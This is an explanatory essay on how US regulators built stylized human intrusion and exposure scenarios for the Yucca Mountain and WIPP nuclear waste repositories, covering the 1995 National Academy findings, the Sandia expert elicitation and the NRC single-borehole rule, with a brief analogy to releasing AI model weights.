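# Stylized human intrusion and reference biosphere scenarios: regulatory assumptions about unpredictable people, in nuclear waste disposal and released AI models

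## Why a repository's safety calculation needs assumptions about future people

A stylized scenario is a simplified, fully specified sequence of events that stands in for many possible futures in a safety calculation. Regulators of nuclear waste disposal rely on such scenarios because the waste stays hazardous for thousands of years, and nobody can say how people will live, farm or drill over that time. A stylized human intrusion scenario specifies how someone breaks into the buried waste, typically by drilling into it without knowing it is there. A reference biosphere specifies the surface environment, including soil, water, farming and climate, that analysts assume when they calculate people's radiation doses.

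The waste in these calculations lies in a deep geological repository, a system of tunnels, vaults or silos at least a few hundred metres down in a rock formation that geologists expect to stay stable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes safety standards for its member states, calls this disposal rather than storage because the operator does not intend to retrieve the waste, even if retrieval may still be possible. The containers and the rock together have to hold the waste and keep it away from the soil and water that people use, but the IAEA considers complete containment for all time neither practicable nor necessary, since the hazard declines with time. A regulator therefore has to ask how much waste will escape, when, and how it will affect the people it reaches.

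### Two American sites and three agencies

In the United States, the Department of Energy (DOE) develops repositories for this waste, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the radiation limits they must meet. For Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes EPA's limits into its own licensing rules and decides whether DOE has met them. For the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, EPA makes that decision itself.

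Yucca Mountain is a desert ridge about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. It is made of tuff, which formed from volcanic ash more than 10 million years ago. According to EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001), DOE planned to put the waste about 300 metres below the surface and 300 to 500 metres above the water table, where little water would touch it. The law capped the repository at 70,000 metric tons. DOE expected about 90 percent of that mass to be spent fuel from commercial reactors and the rest to be high-level waste from defence work, the highly radioactive residue left after reprocessing spent fuel.

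Congress made Yucca Mountain the only candidate site in 1987, and DOE applied for a licence in 2008, but no high-level waste has gone there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste*. The Obama administration suspended the project. Homeland Security News Wire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse* reports that the licensing case is still suspended, with no permission to build and no opening date. In January 2026 DOE invited states to host new nuclear campuses that could include disposal sites, though the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that Yucca Mountain remains the sole authorized candidate. The project has left behind a detailed set of rules and EPA's published reasons for its assumptions about people.

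WIPP, near Carlsbad in southeastern New Mexico, did open. EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1998), the decision that cleared the way, describes a repository 2,150 feet (about 655 metres) down in an ancient salt layer that slowly creeps inward and encloses the containers. The site takes only transuranic waste from nuclear weapons work, which consists of rags, tools, protective gear and sludges containing long-lived radioactive elements heavier than uranium. The law bars high-level waste and commercial spent fuel. By July 2019 DOE had delivered more than 178,500 containers, according to a press release reproduced on the blog Law in Action. EPA reviews the site's compliance every five years.

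### Why the repository must work unattended

Five-yearly reviews cannot go on for as long as the waste lasts. When EPA first proposed general disposal standards in 1982, it assumed that a repository must isolate waste for longer than any guard, fence or inspection programme might remain effective. EPA compared the hazard remaining after tens to hundreds of thousands of years, when the short-lived radioactive material has decayed, to that of a large body of uranium ore. For safety after closure, the IAEA likewise relies mainly on passive features, which are properties of the site, the facility and the waste packages that need no one to operate them.

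Warnings can help for a while, but only if people can find, understand and believe them. EPA requires DOE to leave records and physical markers at WIPP so that later societies do not drill into the waste by accident. DOE submitted a design but said it might take up to a century after closure to settle many of the details. EPA made its approval conditional on a revised schedule that would put the markers in place as soon as possible after closure.

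Unattended operation also means that the safety test must take place before the repository is sealed. EPA observed that a disposal standard can only have an effect while DOE is developing and operating the repository. After the tunnels are sealed, there may be no regulator to notice a fault or operator to correct it, yet most of the harm the standard is meant to limit would come later still. Regulators cannot wait to measure that harm, so they judge a calculation instead. EPA therefore requires "reasonable assurance" that DOE will meet the limits while waste is in storage, with staff and monitors present, but a "reasonable expectation" for the long period after disposal.

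### From waste package to dose

The calculation, called a performance assessment, models how the repository will behave and what doses or releases will result. At Yucca Mountain, it traces the path of water. Some of the rain that falls on the ridge seeps down through the tuff, eventually enters the metal packages, and starts to dissolve the waste inside, either spent fuel or liquid waste that DOE has melted into glass. The water then carries radioactive atoms downward, faster through fractures than through the pores of the rock. Minerals called zeolites can catch some of these atoms.

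Below the water table, groundwater carries the contamination away, generally to the south-southeast. No permanent river or lake lies next to the mountain, so EPA expected people to be exposed mainly by using groundwater. They might drink it, cook with it, eat vegetables and meat raised on it, or breathe in dust left behind when it evaporates. The analyst adds up these exposures to get a yearly dose. A little of the waste would escape as carbon-14 in carbon dioxide gas, which rises through the mountain, spreads around the globe and enters the plants that people eat.

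Analysts express the result in sieverts, a unit that weights the radiation a body receives by the harm it can do. American rules often use an older unit, the rem, which is one hundredth of a sievert. A resident of the United States typically receives about 300 millirem (3 millisieverts) a year from natural background radiation, roughly two-thirds of it from radon gas. EPA's 2001 limit for Yucca Mountain was 15 millirem a year, about what that resident receives from natural sources in eighteen days.

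EPA also expressed the limit as a risk. It estimated 5.75 fatal cancers for every 10,000 rem that a population receives at low dose rates, so 0.015 rem a year corresponds to about 8.5 chances in a million of a fatal cancer. This conversion assumes that risk rises in a straight line from zero dose. EPA acknowledged that the evidence could not settle whether there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm. It cited an analysis by the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements in which the true risk could be 1.5 times higher than the estimate or 4.8 times lower. The range is wide, but scientists have evidence with which to debate it, above all the health records of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

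EPA's *Public-Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001), which assesses what the rule would cost, includes DOE's results for the repository design of the time. DOE projected that nothing would escape in the first 10,000 years if the repository only degraded gradually. All the projected doses in that period came from the small chance that volcanic activity would disrupt the site. EPA was arguing that its rule would add nothing to DOE's costs, so it had reason to stress how comfortably the design passed, though the projections were DOE's own. Even if the packages and the rock perform this well, people could still breach the repository, because a container that resists water for 10,000 years may not resist a drill.

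### Where people enter the calculation

People matter to a performance assessment because someone may breach the barriers and because there is no dose unless someone is exposed.

The IAEA limits the term "human intrusion" to actions that directly disturb a repository's waste, its engineered barriers, or the contaminated ground immediately around them. A farmer who drills a well into contaminated groundwater several miles away is therefore not an intruder, though the farmer may receive a radiation dose.

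How much intrusion matters depends on the site. At WIPP, EPA expected no releases if nobody disturbed the salt. But people drill for oil, gas and minerals in the area, so whether the site complied depended mainly on releases through future boreholes, and therefore heavily on what DOE and EPA assumed about drilling. Apart from groundwater, Yucca Mountain has few known resources that would attract drillers, and EPA adopted a stylized intrusion scenario there instead.

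A repository's safety calculation needs an exposed person, which is easy to overlook. Contaminated groundwater beneath an empty desert gives nobody a dose. To calculate a dose, the analyst has to place someone over the contamination, give that person a well, and decide how much of the water they drink and how much of their food they grow with it. Those choices make up the exposure scenario, and they can affect the calculated dose as much as the properties of the rock do.

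EPA ran into this problem with its first proposal in 1982, which limited the total amount of radioactive material that could escape but not the dose to any individual. The agency thought it likely that people living extremely close to a repository, or breaking into one, would receive doses far above any acceptable limit. The individual limit it added in 1985 applied only to an undisturbed repository, and only to people outside a "controlled area" around the waste. The same leak can therefore pass or fail depending on where the regulator draws the boundary and where it assumes the exposed person is.

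DOE can study the physical steps by testing metals, drilling into the tuff and dating old eruptions, and it can often quantify the uncertainty that remains. It has no comparable way to sample the habits of people who will live thousands of years from now. The National Academy of Sciences told EPA in 1995 that science could predict neither how those people would live nor the probability that they would break into the repository. DOE still has to make assumptions about them, because otherwise it cannot model an intrusion or calculate the dose anyone would receive.

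### Forecasts and conventions

The assumptions that fill such gaps are of different kinds, and a single performance assessment may contain all of them.

- A forecast is a claim about what is likely, such as DOE's estimate that volcanic activity has about 1.6 chances in 100 million of disrupting the Yucca Mountain repository in any one year.
- A worst case supposes that things go about as badly as they credibly could, and DOE leaned that way when it assumed in an earlier assessment that some waste containers would fail prematurely.
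- A simplification leaves out detail to keep the calculation manageable, as when DOE modelled the flow of brine and gas at WIPP in two dimensions rather than three.
- A convention is an assumption that an authority fixes for the purpose of a test, without asserting that it will come true, such as the "reasonably maximally exposed individual" (RMEI), the hypothetical resident whose dose decides compliance at Yucca Mountain.

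The volcano forecast, the two-dimensional model and the RMEI are open to different criticisms. New evidence about volcanoes could refute the forecast, and a three-dimensional model could show that the two-dimensional one leaves out something important. No discovery could show that the RMEI is false, because EPA never claimed that such a person will exist. Critics can still argue that EPA defined the RMEI badly, for example by assuming too little contact with contaminated water.

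Regulators usually base their conventions about future people on facts about present and past people. EPA based the RMEI on the present population around Yucca Mountain and its use of groundwater, and it based the details of intrusion at WIPP on current and historical drilling. If today's habits serve only as an agreed basis for comparing designs, the assumption is purely a convention. But a regulator may also choose today's habits because it expects them to continue, and then call the site safe because of that expectation. If it still describes the assumption as merely agreed, or as science, it is relying on a hidden guess about what is likely, which nobody has had to defend.

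The wording of a rule does not always show which of these has happened, and the difference affects how far anyone should trust a finding that a repository complies. So the question for each rule is whether regulators are honest about settling by assumption what nobody can know.

The same question arises when a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour, because anyone with a copy can run and change the model outside the developer's control. Anyone who judges the release safe beforehand has to assume something about what these users will do, and cannot recall the copies if the assumption is wrong.

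## What the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1995

The Academy gave its advice because Congress wanted a separate safety standard for Yucca Mountain. EPA had issued general disposal standards in 1985, but a federal appeals court sent part of them back in 1987, and EPA did not reissue them until December 1993. In the meantime, Congress ordered EPA, in Section 801 of the Energy Policy Act of 1992, to commission a study from the Academy and then write standards for Yucca Mountain alone, expressed as a maximum annual dose to individual members of the public.

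EPA's standards had to be "based upon and consistent with" what the Academy found and recommended. The study committee reprinted the statute in an appendix, just after its *Biographical Information on Committee Members*, along with the report in which House and Senate negotiators explained the final text. The negotiators wanted scientific guidance from the Academy rather than specific limits, and they did not intend to restrict EPA's discretion over public health. Congress asked three questions:

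- Would a standard based on doses to individuals protect the general public?
- Is it reasonable to assume that people can oversee the closed repository well enough to prevent an unreasonable risk of a breach, or doses above the limits?
- Can anyone make "scientifically supportable predictions" of the probability that human intrusion will breach the repository's barriers over 10,000 years?

The negotiators added that the Academy might also look at predictions of natural events, which invited a comparison between geology and society.

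Congress had already given the second question a provisional answer. It told the NRC to assume that engineered barriers and DOE's oversight after closure would be enough to prevent such breaches and doses, but only to the extent that this was consistent with the Academy's findings, which left the Academy free to reject the assumption. The negotiators described this as assuming that civilization and oversight of the site would both continue.

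Robert Fri, a former deputy administrator of EPA, led the committee of 15, most of them engineers, earth scientists and specialists in radiation and health. The National Research Council, which organizes the Academy's studies, issued the committee's report, *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards*, in 1995. The committee answered yes to the first question, provided that policy makers and the public accept that very low doses pose a negligible risk. It answered no to the other two.

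### Why the committee rejected an intrusion probability

EPA's general standards required DOE to estimate how often people would break into a repository as well as how much material would escape. The National Research Council committee found no scientifically supportable way to predict the probability of a breach over 10,000 years, and concluded that nobody can predict the probability that someone will notice a breach and repair it. Nobody knows which resources people will discover or come to value enough to drill for. Future exploration technology is just as uncertain, and the committee noted that better geophysical surveys from the surface could greatly reduce the number of exploratory boreholes.

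The first of these premises nearly restates the conclusion. The argument rests mainly on resources and technology, because the drilling rate depends on what people want from the ground and whether they must drill to find it. People might drill into a ridge they now ignore if they came to want a mineral that nobody mines today, or leave a rich ridge alone if they had a good enough scanner. Repair would remain a problem even if the drilling rate were known, because it determines how long a breach leaks.

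These premises rest on a broader one, which the committee gave in answering the question about oversight. It said there is no scientific basis for long-term projections of the social, institutional or technological state of future societies. Nobody could therefore count on active institutional controls, such as guards and inspections. The committee also found no technical basis for forecasting how long markers, monuments and records would remain reliable. Its answer removed the support for the assumption that Congress had given the NRC.

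The committee still recommended oversight, records and markers because it believed they would reduce the risk of intrusion, at least in the near term. This is a claim about what is likely, but the committee presented it as a belief and attached no number to it. A regulator can require markers based on that belief without claiming to know how many intrusions they will prevent.

The committee similarly concluded that scientists cannot predict who will live above the contaminated groundwater or how they will use it. It said that once a regulator adopts an exposure scenario, analysts can calculate the risk with about as much uncertainty as they face in the geology. The scenario fixes the assumptions about people, so the result leaves out uncertainty about their future habits, even though that uncertainty is as large as before.

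The committee advised EPA to start from the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which call for present-day knowledge and "cautious, but reasonable" assumptions. The committee's members could not fully agree on whom to assume would live above the contamination, and one of them, Thomas Pigford, published a dissent.

### How different is geology?

The committee refused to predict human intrusion over 10,000 years, but it was far more confident about geology. It judged that analysts could put usable bounds on the physical and geologic processes at Yucca Mountain for about a million years, the period over which the geologic record suggests the area will stay relatively stable. It made the same judgment about the probabilities and effects of climate change, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. The National Research Council therefore advised EPA to drop its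 10,000-year cutoff and test the repository at the time of highest risk, which might be hundreds of thousands of years away.

There is a good reason to estimate a rate for volcanic eruptions but not for human intrusion. Past eruptions left a long record in rock that geologists can date, and the processes behind them change slowly. DOE's yearly estimate for volcanic disruption of the repository amounts to a probability of about 1.6 percent over a million years, and better dating could correct it. By contrast, people have drilled for oil for less than two centuries, and their methods and reasons have changed repeatedly in that time. Drillers also respond to prices, laws and warnings.

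The committee applied slightly different tests to geology and human intrusion. It asked whether the geological uncertainties were "sufficiently boundable", but whether anyone could predict the probability of intrusion, which was how Congress had worded the question. Applying the same test to both would mean asking whether anyone can put bounds on that probability. The committee's premises suggest that nobody can do so usefully, though this is a further step in the argument. Someone who can predict neither resources nor technology has no scientific grounds for ruling out either very little drilling or a great deal. Deciding whether uncertainties are "sufficiently" boundable also takes judgment because, as the committee acknowledged, no experiment can directly confirm how the repository will behave over such periods.

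Some of the physical quantities also depend on people. For instance, the amount of rain that seeps into Yucca Mountain depends partly on greenhouse gas emissions and perhaps on deliberate attempts to change the weather. If the site was wetter in the past than people are likely to make it, geologists can use the past climate as an upper bound, whatever causes the new rain. They would need to know how large the change could be, but not how probable it is.

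Geology limits what people can do. Farmers need soil and water they can reach, and one of the committee's two approaches to the exposure scenario explicitly considered how the site's physical features might affect where people live. In the near future, the people at highest risk are those who already live in the path of the groundwater. Our knowledge of society therefore becomes less reliable the further ahead we look, and the committee relied on this when it said that markers and oversight would help at first. Society is much harder to predict than geology over 10,000 years, but the difference is much smaller over the first century or two.

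### What a regulator can still calculate

The committee concluded that analysts can calculate what would happen if people intruded on a repository, although it rejected any estimate of how often they will. It recommended a consequence-only test, which assumes that an event happens and sets a limit on its effects. As a simple example, it considered one borehole of a specified diameter, drilled from the surface through a waste canister to the aquifer below. The driller does not know about the waste and does not recognize the hazard after hitting it.

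Analysts would then use the same methods, biosphere and critical group as for the undisturbed repository. (A critical group is a small, fairly uniform group of people representing those expected to receive the highest doses.) The National Research Council recommended that the resulting risk not exceed the limit for the undisturbed case, because a suitable repository should still isolate waste acceptably after "some type of intrusion". The Council left EPA free to choose another limit. EPA later turned the example into a rule.

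This test does not require an estimate of how likely intrusion is. The committee defined risk as an expected value, so if a single intrusion has probability *p* and would cause a risk *C* to a member of the critical group, the risk from that possibility is *p* × *C*. The test sets *p* to 1 and requires *C* to be no greater than the limit *L*. Since no probability exceeds 1, *p* × *C* is then also no greater than *L*, however likely the intrusion really is.

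The guarantee covers only one intrusion of the kind specified. Ten similar boreholes could add up to a risk of 10 × *C*, and a mine or tunnel might do more damage than a borehole through one canister. Someone therefore still has to judge how many intrusions to assume and how severe.

The committee wanted EPA to make that judgment through public rulemaking, with contributions from all interested parties. It wanted EPA to set the exposure scenario the same way, and recommended against making the licence applicant, DOE, propose and defend one. If DOE had to supply the scenario, it would be choosing the assumptions about future people's habits that regulators would use to judge its own design. Opponents could challenge those assumptions at the licensing hearing, but neither side could produce evidence about people who do not yet exist.

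In the preface to the National Research Council volume, Fri conceded that there is "no sharp dividing line between science and policy". The committee offered its policy suggestions as starting points for EPA's rulemaking and said that the final rule could differ markedly from them. Section 801 made it harder to treat them as only suggestions, because it required EPA's standards to be consistent with the Academy's recommendations as well as its findings. EPA could be tempted to present a policy suggestion as a scientific requirement because it came from the Academy.

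### Sixteen experts and a probability

DOE had already taken the opposite course at WIPP by choosing to predict the rate of intrusion from subjective judgment, as *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments* explains. EPA's general standards required DOE to estimate the probability of releases over 10,000 years. At WIPP that meant estimating intrusion, because earlier calculations indicated that nothing would migrate out of the undisturbed repository for 50,000 years.

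*Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how Sandia National Laboratories collected the judgments. Sandia asked professional societies, government agencies and public interest groups for nominations and received 126. Seventy nominees expressed interest, and three professors, including Hora, selected 16 of them from fields such as law, physics, climatology and futures research. The Academy's committee later hired Detlof von Winterfeldt to review the literature on intrusion.

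The experts formed four teams of four, named Boston, Southwest, Washington A and Washington B. They toured WIPP, received training in probability and spent about two weeks developing their own accounts of possible future societies. At a second meeting, Hora and von Winterfeldt helped them express their views as probabilities. They were free to look beyond drilling, so they also considered tunnels, dams, archaeology and wells for injecting liquid waste underground.

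The Southwest team's calculation shows how the method worked. The team gave the United States one chance in 1,000 of keeping political control of the area throughout the 10,000 years, so almost everything depended on what happened under other governments. It then considered how technology might develop and averaged its members' estimates of the chance of intrusion in each case:

- Technology advances steadily (probability 0.475), with a 2 percent chance of intrusion.
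- Technology declines steadily (0.0875), with an 11.3 percent chance.
- Technology collapses and recovers, perhaps repeatedly (0.4375), with a 13.8 percent chance.

Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives about 8 percent. Three-quarters of that comes from the pattern of collapse and recovery, in which people forget the waste but regain the ability to drill. The team thought intrusion was less likely under steady progress, because people would probably detect the waste and understand the danger.

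Hora and colleagues did not combine the teams' answers, because the teams had defined intrusion in different ways. These are the main results for inadvertent intrusion:

| Team | What the team estimated | Probability over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Oil and gas drilling | 0.037 |
| Boston | Injection wells, by individual member | 0.011, 0.290 and 0.823 |
| Southwest | Any intrusion | About 0.08 |
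| Washington A (three of four members) | Any intrusion | 0.23 in the first 200 years, plus 0.17 later |
| Washington B | Oil and gas drilling | 0.010 |
| Washington B | Archaeological and scientific investigation | 0.030 |

Washington B's results also contain an arithmetical error. The report's summary gives the team's expected number of boreholes over the first 500 years as 0.93 per square mile, but the underlying calculation uses a drilling probability of 0.272 in one place and 0.068 in another. The team had said that drilling would occur only if effective government control failed (probability 0.2), but the larger number comes from multiplying by the probability that control lasts (0.8). With the correct factor throughout, the expected number falls to about a quarter of a borehole per square mile.

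### Does the spread support the Academy?

The three estimates for injection wells differ by a factor of about 75, although they all came from members of one team. They are also the weakest in the study. Sandia obtained them by letter after the meetings, the fourth member did not reply, and the other three did not explain their estimates. Hora and colleagues were not fully confident in them, so it would be unfair to judge the whole exercise by this result.

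Elsewhere the experts were closer together. The Southwest members' calculated medians ran from 3 to 22 percent, and the authors pointed out that estimates in such exercises often differ by several orders of magnitude. The two teams that estimated the chance of any intrusion put it at about 8 and 41 percent, a factor of five apart. EPA's guidance at the time allowed DOE to ignore events with less than one chance in 10,000 over the whole period. Even Washington B's estimate for oil and gas drilling is a hundred times that threshold. If the experts were even roughly right, DOE could not dismiss intrusion as too unlikely to consider.

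But agreement within a team is weak evidence. The members had heard the same briefings and developed their scenarios together, and two members of the Washington A team gave identical answers at almost every step. No one can check forecasts about the next 10,000 years to learn which experts to trust. Close agreement among all 16 would not have answered the Academy's objection, because it could have meant only that they shared the same assumptions.

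The reasons for the disagreement support the Academy better than the size of the disagreement does. Three Washington A members thought that the chance of effective guards and oversight would halve every 25 years if present trends in population and resource use continued, leaving almost none after 200 years. The fourth thought the chance would still be 90 percent after 200 years and would reach zero only after 2,000. He put the overall probability of intrusion at 7 percent, but his answers implied 70 percent if nobody guarded the site. His estimate therefore depended on how long institutions last, which the Academy said science cannot forecast.

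The estimated timing of intrusion is more awkward for the Academy. Boston and Washington B expected drilling for resources to end within about 300 to 500 years, and three Washington A members placed more than half of the probability in the first 200 years. If these estimates are right, much of the danger comes early, when present drilling, prices and institutions are still some guide. The committee's argument is weakest for those centuries. A regulator could accept that nobody can predict intrusion over 10,000 years and still ask for an estimate covering the first two or three hundred.

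Hora and colleagues did not claim to make the kind of prediction Congress asked about. They wrote that "predicting what the future will be is folly", and thought the qualitative findings might be more valuable than the probabilities. For example, two of the teams recommended considering whether to leave WIPP unmarked, because markers might attract curious people. The disagreement between Sandia and the Academy was about what a regulator should do without a scientific prediction.

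Elicited probabilities let analysts weigh one danger against another and let others criticize the experts' reasoning. Some analysts kept using probabilities after 1995. *A Probabilistic Derivation of Waste Concentration Limits* (Shott, Yucel and colleagues, 1999) treated the occurrence of inadvertent intrusion probabilistically at two other radioactive waste sites, on the Nevada Test Site next to Yucca Mountain. The drawback of elicited probabilities for a licensing decision is that the result can depend on who sits on the panel. With the consequences held fixed, replacing one Boston member's estimate for injection wells with another's could change the calculated risk 75-fold.

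The Sandia authors' best reply is that analysts will rely on judgment even if no one formally asks for it, so it is better to collect it openly. This also applies to the Academy's borehole. Washington A's estimates imply a 20 percent chance of intrusion by people looking for resources and a 16 percent chance of intrusion through tunnelling, autonomous machines and similar activities. A regulator who tests only a single borehole has to explain why it can represent those other intrusions or why the test can leave them out.

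## The single borehole that Yucca Mountain must withstand

In 2001 EPA turned the Academy's example of a borehole into a requirement for Yucca Mountain. DOE must show that if someone drills one hole through one waste package, the RMEI will not receive more than a set dose. EPA's version is in 40 CFR 197.25 and 197.26. NRC carried it into 10 CFR 63.321 and 63.322, the rules under which it would license the repository. Section 63.321 sets the dose limits and requires DOE to determine when the drilling would happen. Section 63.322 describes the drilling.

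EPA deliberately left part of that description to NRC. In its notice of the 2001 rule, EPA noted that nobody could run the calculation from its text alone, because it had not specified how radioactive material leaves the broken package and travels down the hole. EPA also let NRC require analyses of other intrusions if NRC needed them for a licensing decision.

### The seven clauses

NRC's *Human intrusion scenario*, the current text of section 63.322, lists seven assumptions that DOE must make.

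| Clause | What DOE must assume | What this leaves out | Effect on the calculated dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | One intrusion, by people exploring for groundwater | Further boreholes, mines, tunnels and deliberate entry | Lowers it, compared with several intrusions |
| (b) | The hole goes directly through a degraded waste package and into the uppermost aquifer | Holes that miss the packages or stop above the water | Raises it |
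| (c) | The drillers use techniques now common in the region | Tools that cut metal easily, and surveys that would reveal the waste | Could raise or lower it |
| (d) | Nobody seals the hole carefully, and natural processes gradually alter it | A plug that would keep water out | Raises it |
| (e) | No solid particles of waste fall into the hole | Fragments of waste dropping towards the aquifer | Lowers it |
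| (f) | Only material that water carries down to the aquifer counts | Waste brought to the surface, and the drillers' own exposure | Lowers it |
| (g) | Unlikely natural events cause no releases | A volcanic eruption, for example | Lowers it |

Four of the clauses remove possible sources of dose, so the scenario is not a worst case. EPA accepted that anyone looking for water would most probably drill in the valleys next to Yucca Mountain rather than from its crest, and a hole through the crest could easily pass between two packages. Under clauses (a) and (b), the driller works from the crest and hits a package, so the scenario is not a forecast either.

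Under clause (c), DOE cannot take credit for the better surface surveys that the Academy thought might reduce drilling, but it also does not have to consider a future drill that goes through metal as easily as rock. The clause also determines the size of the hole, which DOE set at about 20 centimetres across, based on present water wells.

Clauses (e) and (f) limit how waste can reach the RMEI. DOE counts atoms that dissolve in water and colloids, which are particles small enough to stay suspended in it. It does not count pieces of spent fuel that fall down the hole or come up with the drilling fluid. Section 63.321 requires DOE to include every way the contamination could expose the RMEI once it reaches the groundwater, such as through drinking water and locally grown food.

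"Unlikely" events in clause (g) are those with less than one chance in 10, but at least one chance in 10,000, of happening within 10,000 years. DOE must include these events when it assesses the repository without human intrusion, but exclude them when it assesses the borehole scenario.

### When would drillers fail to notice?

The clauses describe the drillers but leave the date of the drilling to DOE, which has to determine "the earliest time after disposal" at which a waste package would be so degraded that someone could drill through it without noticing. EPA based this on drillers' experience, which suggested that they would probably need a special bit to get through an intact package. The date determines how much of the waste has decayed before the hole opens a path to the aquifer.

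DOE concluded in its *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety analysis report in its licence application, that for the first 200,000 years after closure nobody could drill through a waste package without noticing. It based this conclusion on a forecast of corrosion and an account of how people drill for water.

A driller would have to get through two barriers. Over the packages DOE planned to place drip shields, titanium covers that keep water off them. Each package has an outer shell of Alloy 22, a nickel alloy that resists corrosion, around a stainless steel vessel. DOE projected that these metals would corrode extremely slowly:

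- The chance that ordinary corrosion makes a drip shield fail is only 1 in 10,000 before about 230,000 years, and 5 percent before 280,000 years.
- There is a 5 percent chance that fine cracks open in the lid welds of any package before about 170,000 years, but a driller's bit would not be affected by them.
- There is a 5 percent chance that corrosion opens a hole in the wall of any package before about 600,000 years.

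Water-well drillers in the region typically use roller bits, which crush and chip brittle rock. Titanium and Alloy 22 are ductile, so they stretch and tear instead of chipping. People normally bore through such metals with milling tools, which water drillers rarely use. DOE therefore expected a roller bit to slide off the curved drip shield or wear out.

DOE also described what the driller would notice at the surface. When the bit broke through the roof of a waste tunnel 5.5 metres wide, the drilling fluid would drain away, the drill string would drop, and the rig would shake. DOE expected some tunnels to collapse within 10,000 years, and accepted that rubble would make these signs less obvious. Drilling would slow if the bit began to cut into the metal barriers, and DOE assumed that a driller would notice if the speed changed by a factor of 1.5. It calculated that the barriers at room temperature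 were 1.5 to 46 times as strong as the surrounding rock, depending on the rock, the metal and the measure of strength.

The low end of that range only just meets DOE's threshold. At 200°C, as in the repository's early, hot period, the lowest ratio for the drip shield falls to 1.1, and DOE conceded that a driller would not notice a difference this small from drilling speed alone. But it added that the bit would next hit the waste package, whose shell keeps more of its strength when hot. Together with the lost fluid and the falling drill string, this makes a good case that a driller would notice something.

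What the driller would do next is much less certain. A curious driller might recognize a metal object underground without knowing that it contains nuclear waste, then fetch a milling tool and continue, perhaps within a few centuries of closure. This would still be inadvertent intrusion, since the driller would not know about the waste. DOE does not have to consider this case, because the timing clause covers only drillers who notice nothing. The 200,000-year date therefore depends on an assumption about how drillers behave as well as on how fast titanium corrodes.

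DOE called the date conservative, and by its own corrosion figures it was. DOE placed the intrusion 30,000 years before the drip shields' chance of failing reaches 1 in 10,000. It also ignored that the package would probably outlast its shield by hundreds of thousands of years.

The date is less certain when sudden damage is considered. DOE left out early manufacturing failures, volcanic activity and damaging earthquakes as "unlikely", using the definition based on 10,000 years. But an event with just under one chance in 10 of happening in each 10,000-year period has about an 88 percent chance of happening at least once in 200,000 years. For example, DOE put the chance that large falling rocks would rupture a drip shield's plates at less than 6 percent in 10,000 years. If the chance were close to 6 percent in every 10,000-year period, it would be about 70 percent over 200,000 years. The package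 would still be there under a ruptured shield, so this may not bring the date forward by much. But DOE can exclude damage as unlikely even when it may well have happened by the date of the drilling.

### The dose DOE calculated

DOE placed the hole at a random point in the repository and assumed the drill would hit a waste package, with about a 70 percent chance that the package held commercial spent fuel rather than other waste. In this scenario, water seeps into the broken package, dissolves some of the waste and carries it 190 metres down the hole to the water table. DOE used the higher water table it expects in a wetter climate, which shortens the route.

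Some of DOE's modelling choices made the result worse. It assumed that the damaged shield and package would not divert any of the water, and that a single open crack would run all the way down the rubble in the hole. The amount of water is nevertheless tiny, because DOE multiplied the natural rate of seepage by the area of the hole. In one case that DOE worked through in detail, 26.9 millimetres of water a year enter a hole with an area of 0.0324 square metres:

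0.0269 m × 0.0324 m² ≈ 0.00087 m³ a year

This is a little less than a litre of water a year. The water would take under three years to reach the water table, but 99 percent of the spent fuel would take about 70,000 years to degrade.

DOE ran the model 9,000 times, pairing each of 300 sets of values for uncertain physical quantities with 30 combinations of package type and location. It averaged the 30 doses for each set and took the median of the 300 averages. The median dose peaks about 2,500 years after the drilling, at less than 0.011 millirem a year. The 5th and 95th percentiles at that time are about 0.0012 and 0.029 millirem a year. A resident of the United States receives 0.011 millirem from natural background radiation in about 20 minutes.

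About 99 percent of the peak comes from technetium-99 and iodine-129, which dissolve easily and move with the water. Plutonium-242 becomes the main source much later, because it dissolves poorly and sticks to the rock.

The dose is low mainly because the hole opens only one of about 11,000 packages and lets in very little water. The long delay before the drilling matters less. Technetium-99 has a half-life of 213,000 years, so slightly more than half of it would remain when the drilling happened, and iodine-129, which lasts far longer, would hardly have decayed. If the drilling happened soon after closure, the dose from these two would be at most about twice as high, although shorter-lived materials could add to it.

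DOE also left out leaks through cracks that earthquakes might have made in the package before the drilling. Its main assessment of the repository already included those leaks, and material that had leaked out earlier could not go down the borehole later. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to isolate the dose that the drilling adds.

### What does passing the test show?

The test considers only consequences because EPA, NRC and DOE do not estimate how often people will drill. DOE used probabilities for corrosion, for the package the drill hits and for its location, but treated the drilling as certain. EPA adopted the Academy's stated purpose for the exercise, "to inform a qualitative judgment" about the site and the design, and called the quality being judged resilience.

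If DOE's model is right, the repository as a whole would still work after one package was broken. The rest of the waste would stay in place, and the rock and groundwater would reduce what reaches the RMEI, about 18 kilometres away. The result does not measure how likely intrusion is, or how it would affect a drilling crew or people who dug a mine through the waste.

DOE's median dose is roughly 9,000 times lower than the 100 millirem that EPA eventually allowed. A repository with considerably worse packages might also pass, because a narrow hole through one package can release only a limited amount of radioactive material. The test can identify a site where a single breach would be disastrous, but it is a poor way to compare safer designs.

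### The drillers' own dose

The people in most danger from drilling into nuclear waste would probably be the drillers and anyone who lived near the material they brought up. EPA recognized that someone could one day live directly above the repository and come into contact with this waste, but it left that person out of the test. It argued that this exposure would result directly from the drilling and depend on details such as how the crew worked, so estimating it would give no information about how well the repository contains waste after a breach. EPA wanted to measure the gradual leak down the hole, which depends on the site and the design.

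This is a good reason to leave the drillers out when the aim is to assess the rock and the barriers. It is less convincing on public health grounds, which EPA used to justify including human intrusion in the standard. EPA argued that no one can rule out intrusion and that it can expose the public to radiation. Both points also apply to the waste that drilling brings to the surface. In 1982 EPA expected intruders to receive doses far above any acceptable limit, and it excluded their dose from the Yucca Mountain test without showing that it would be small.

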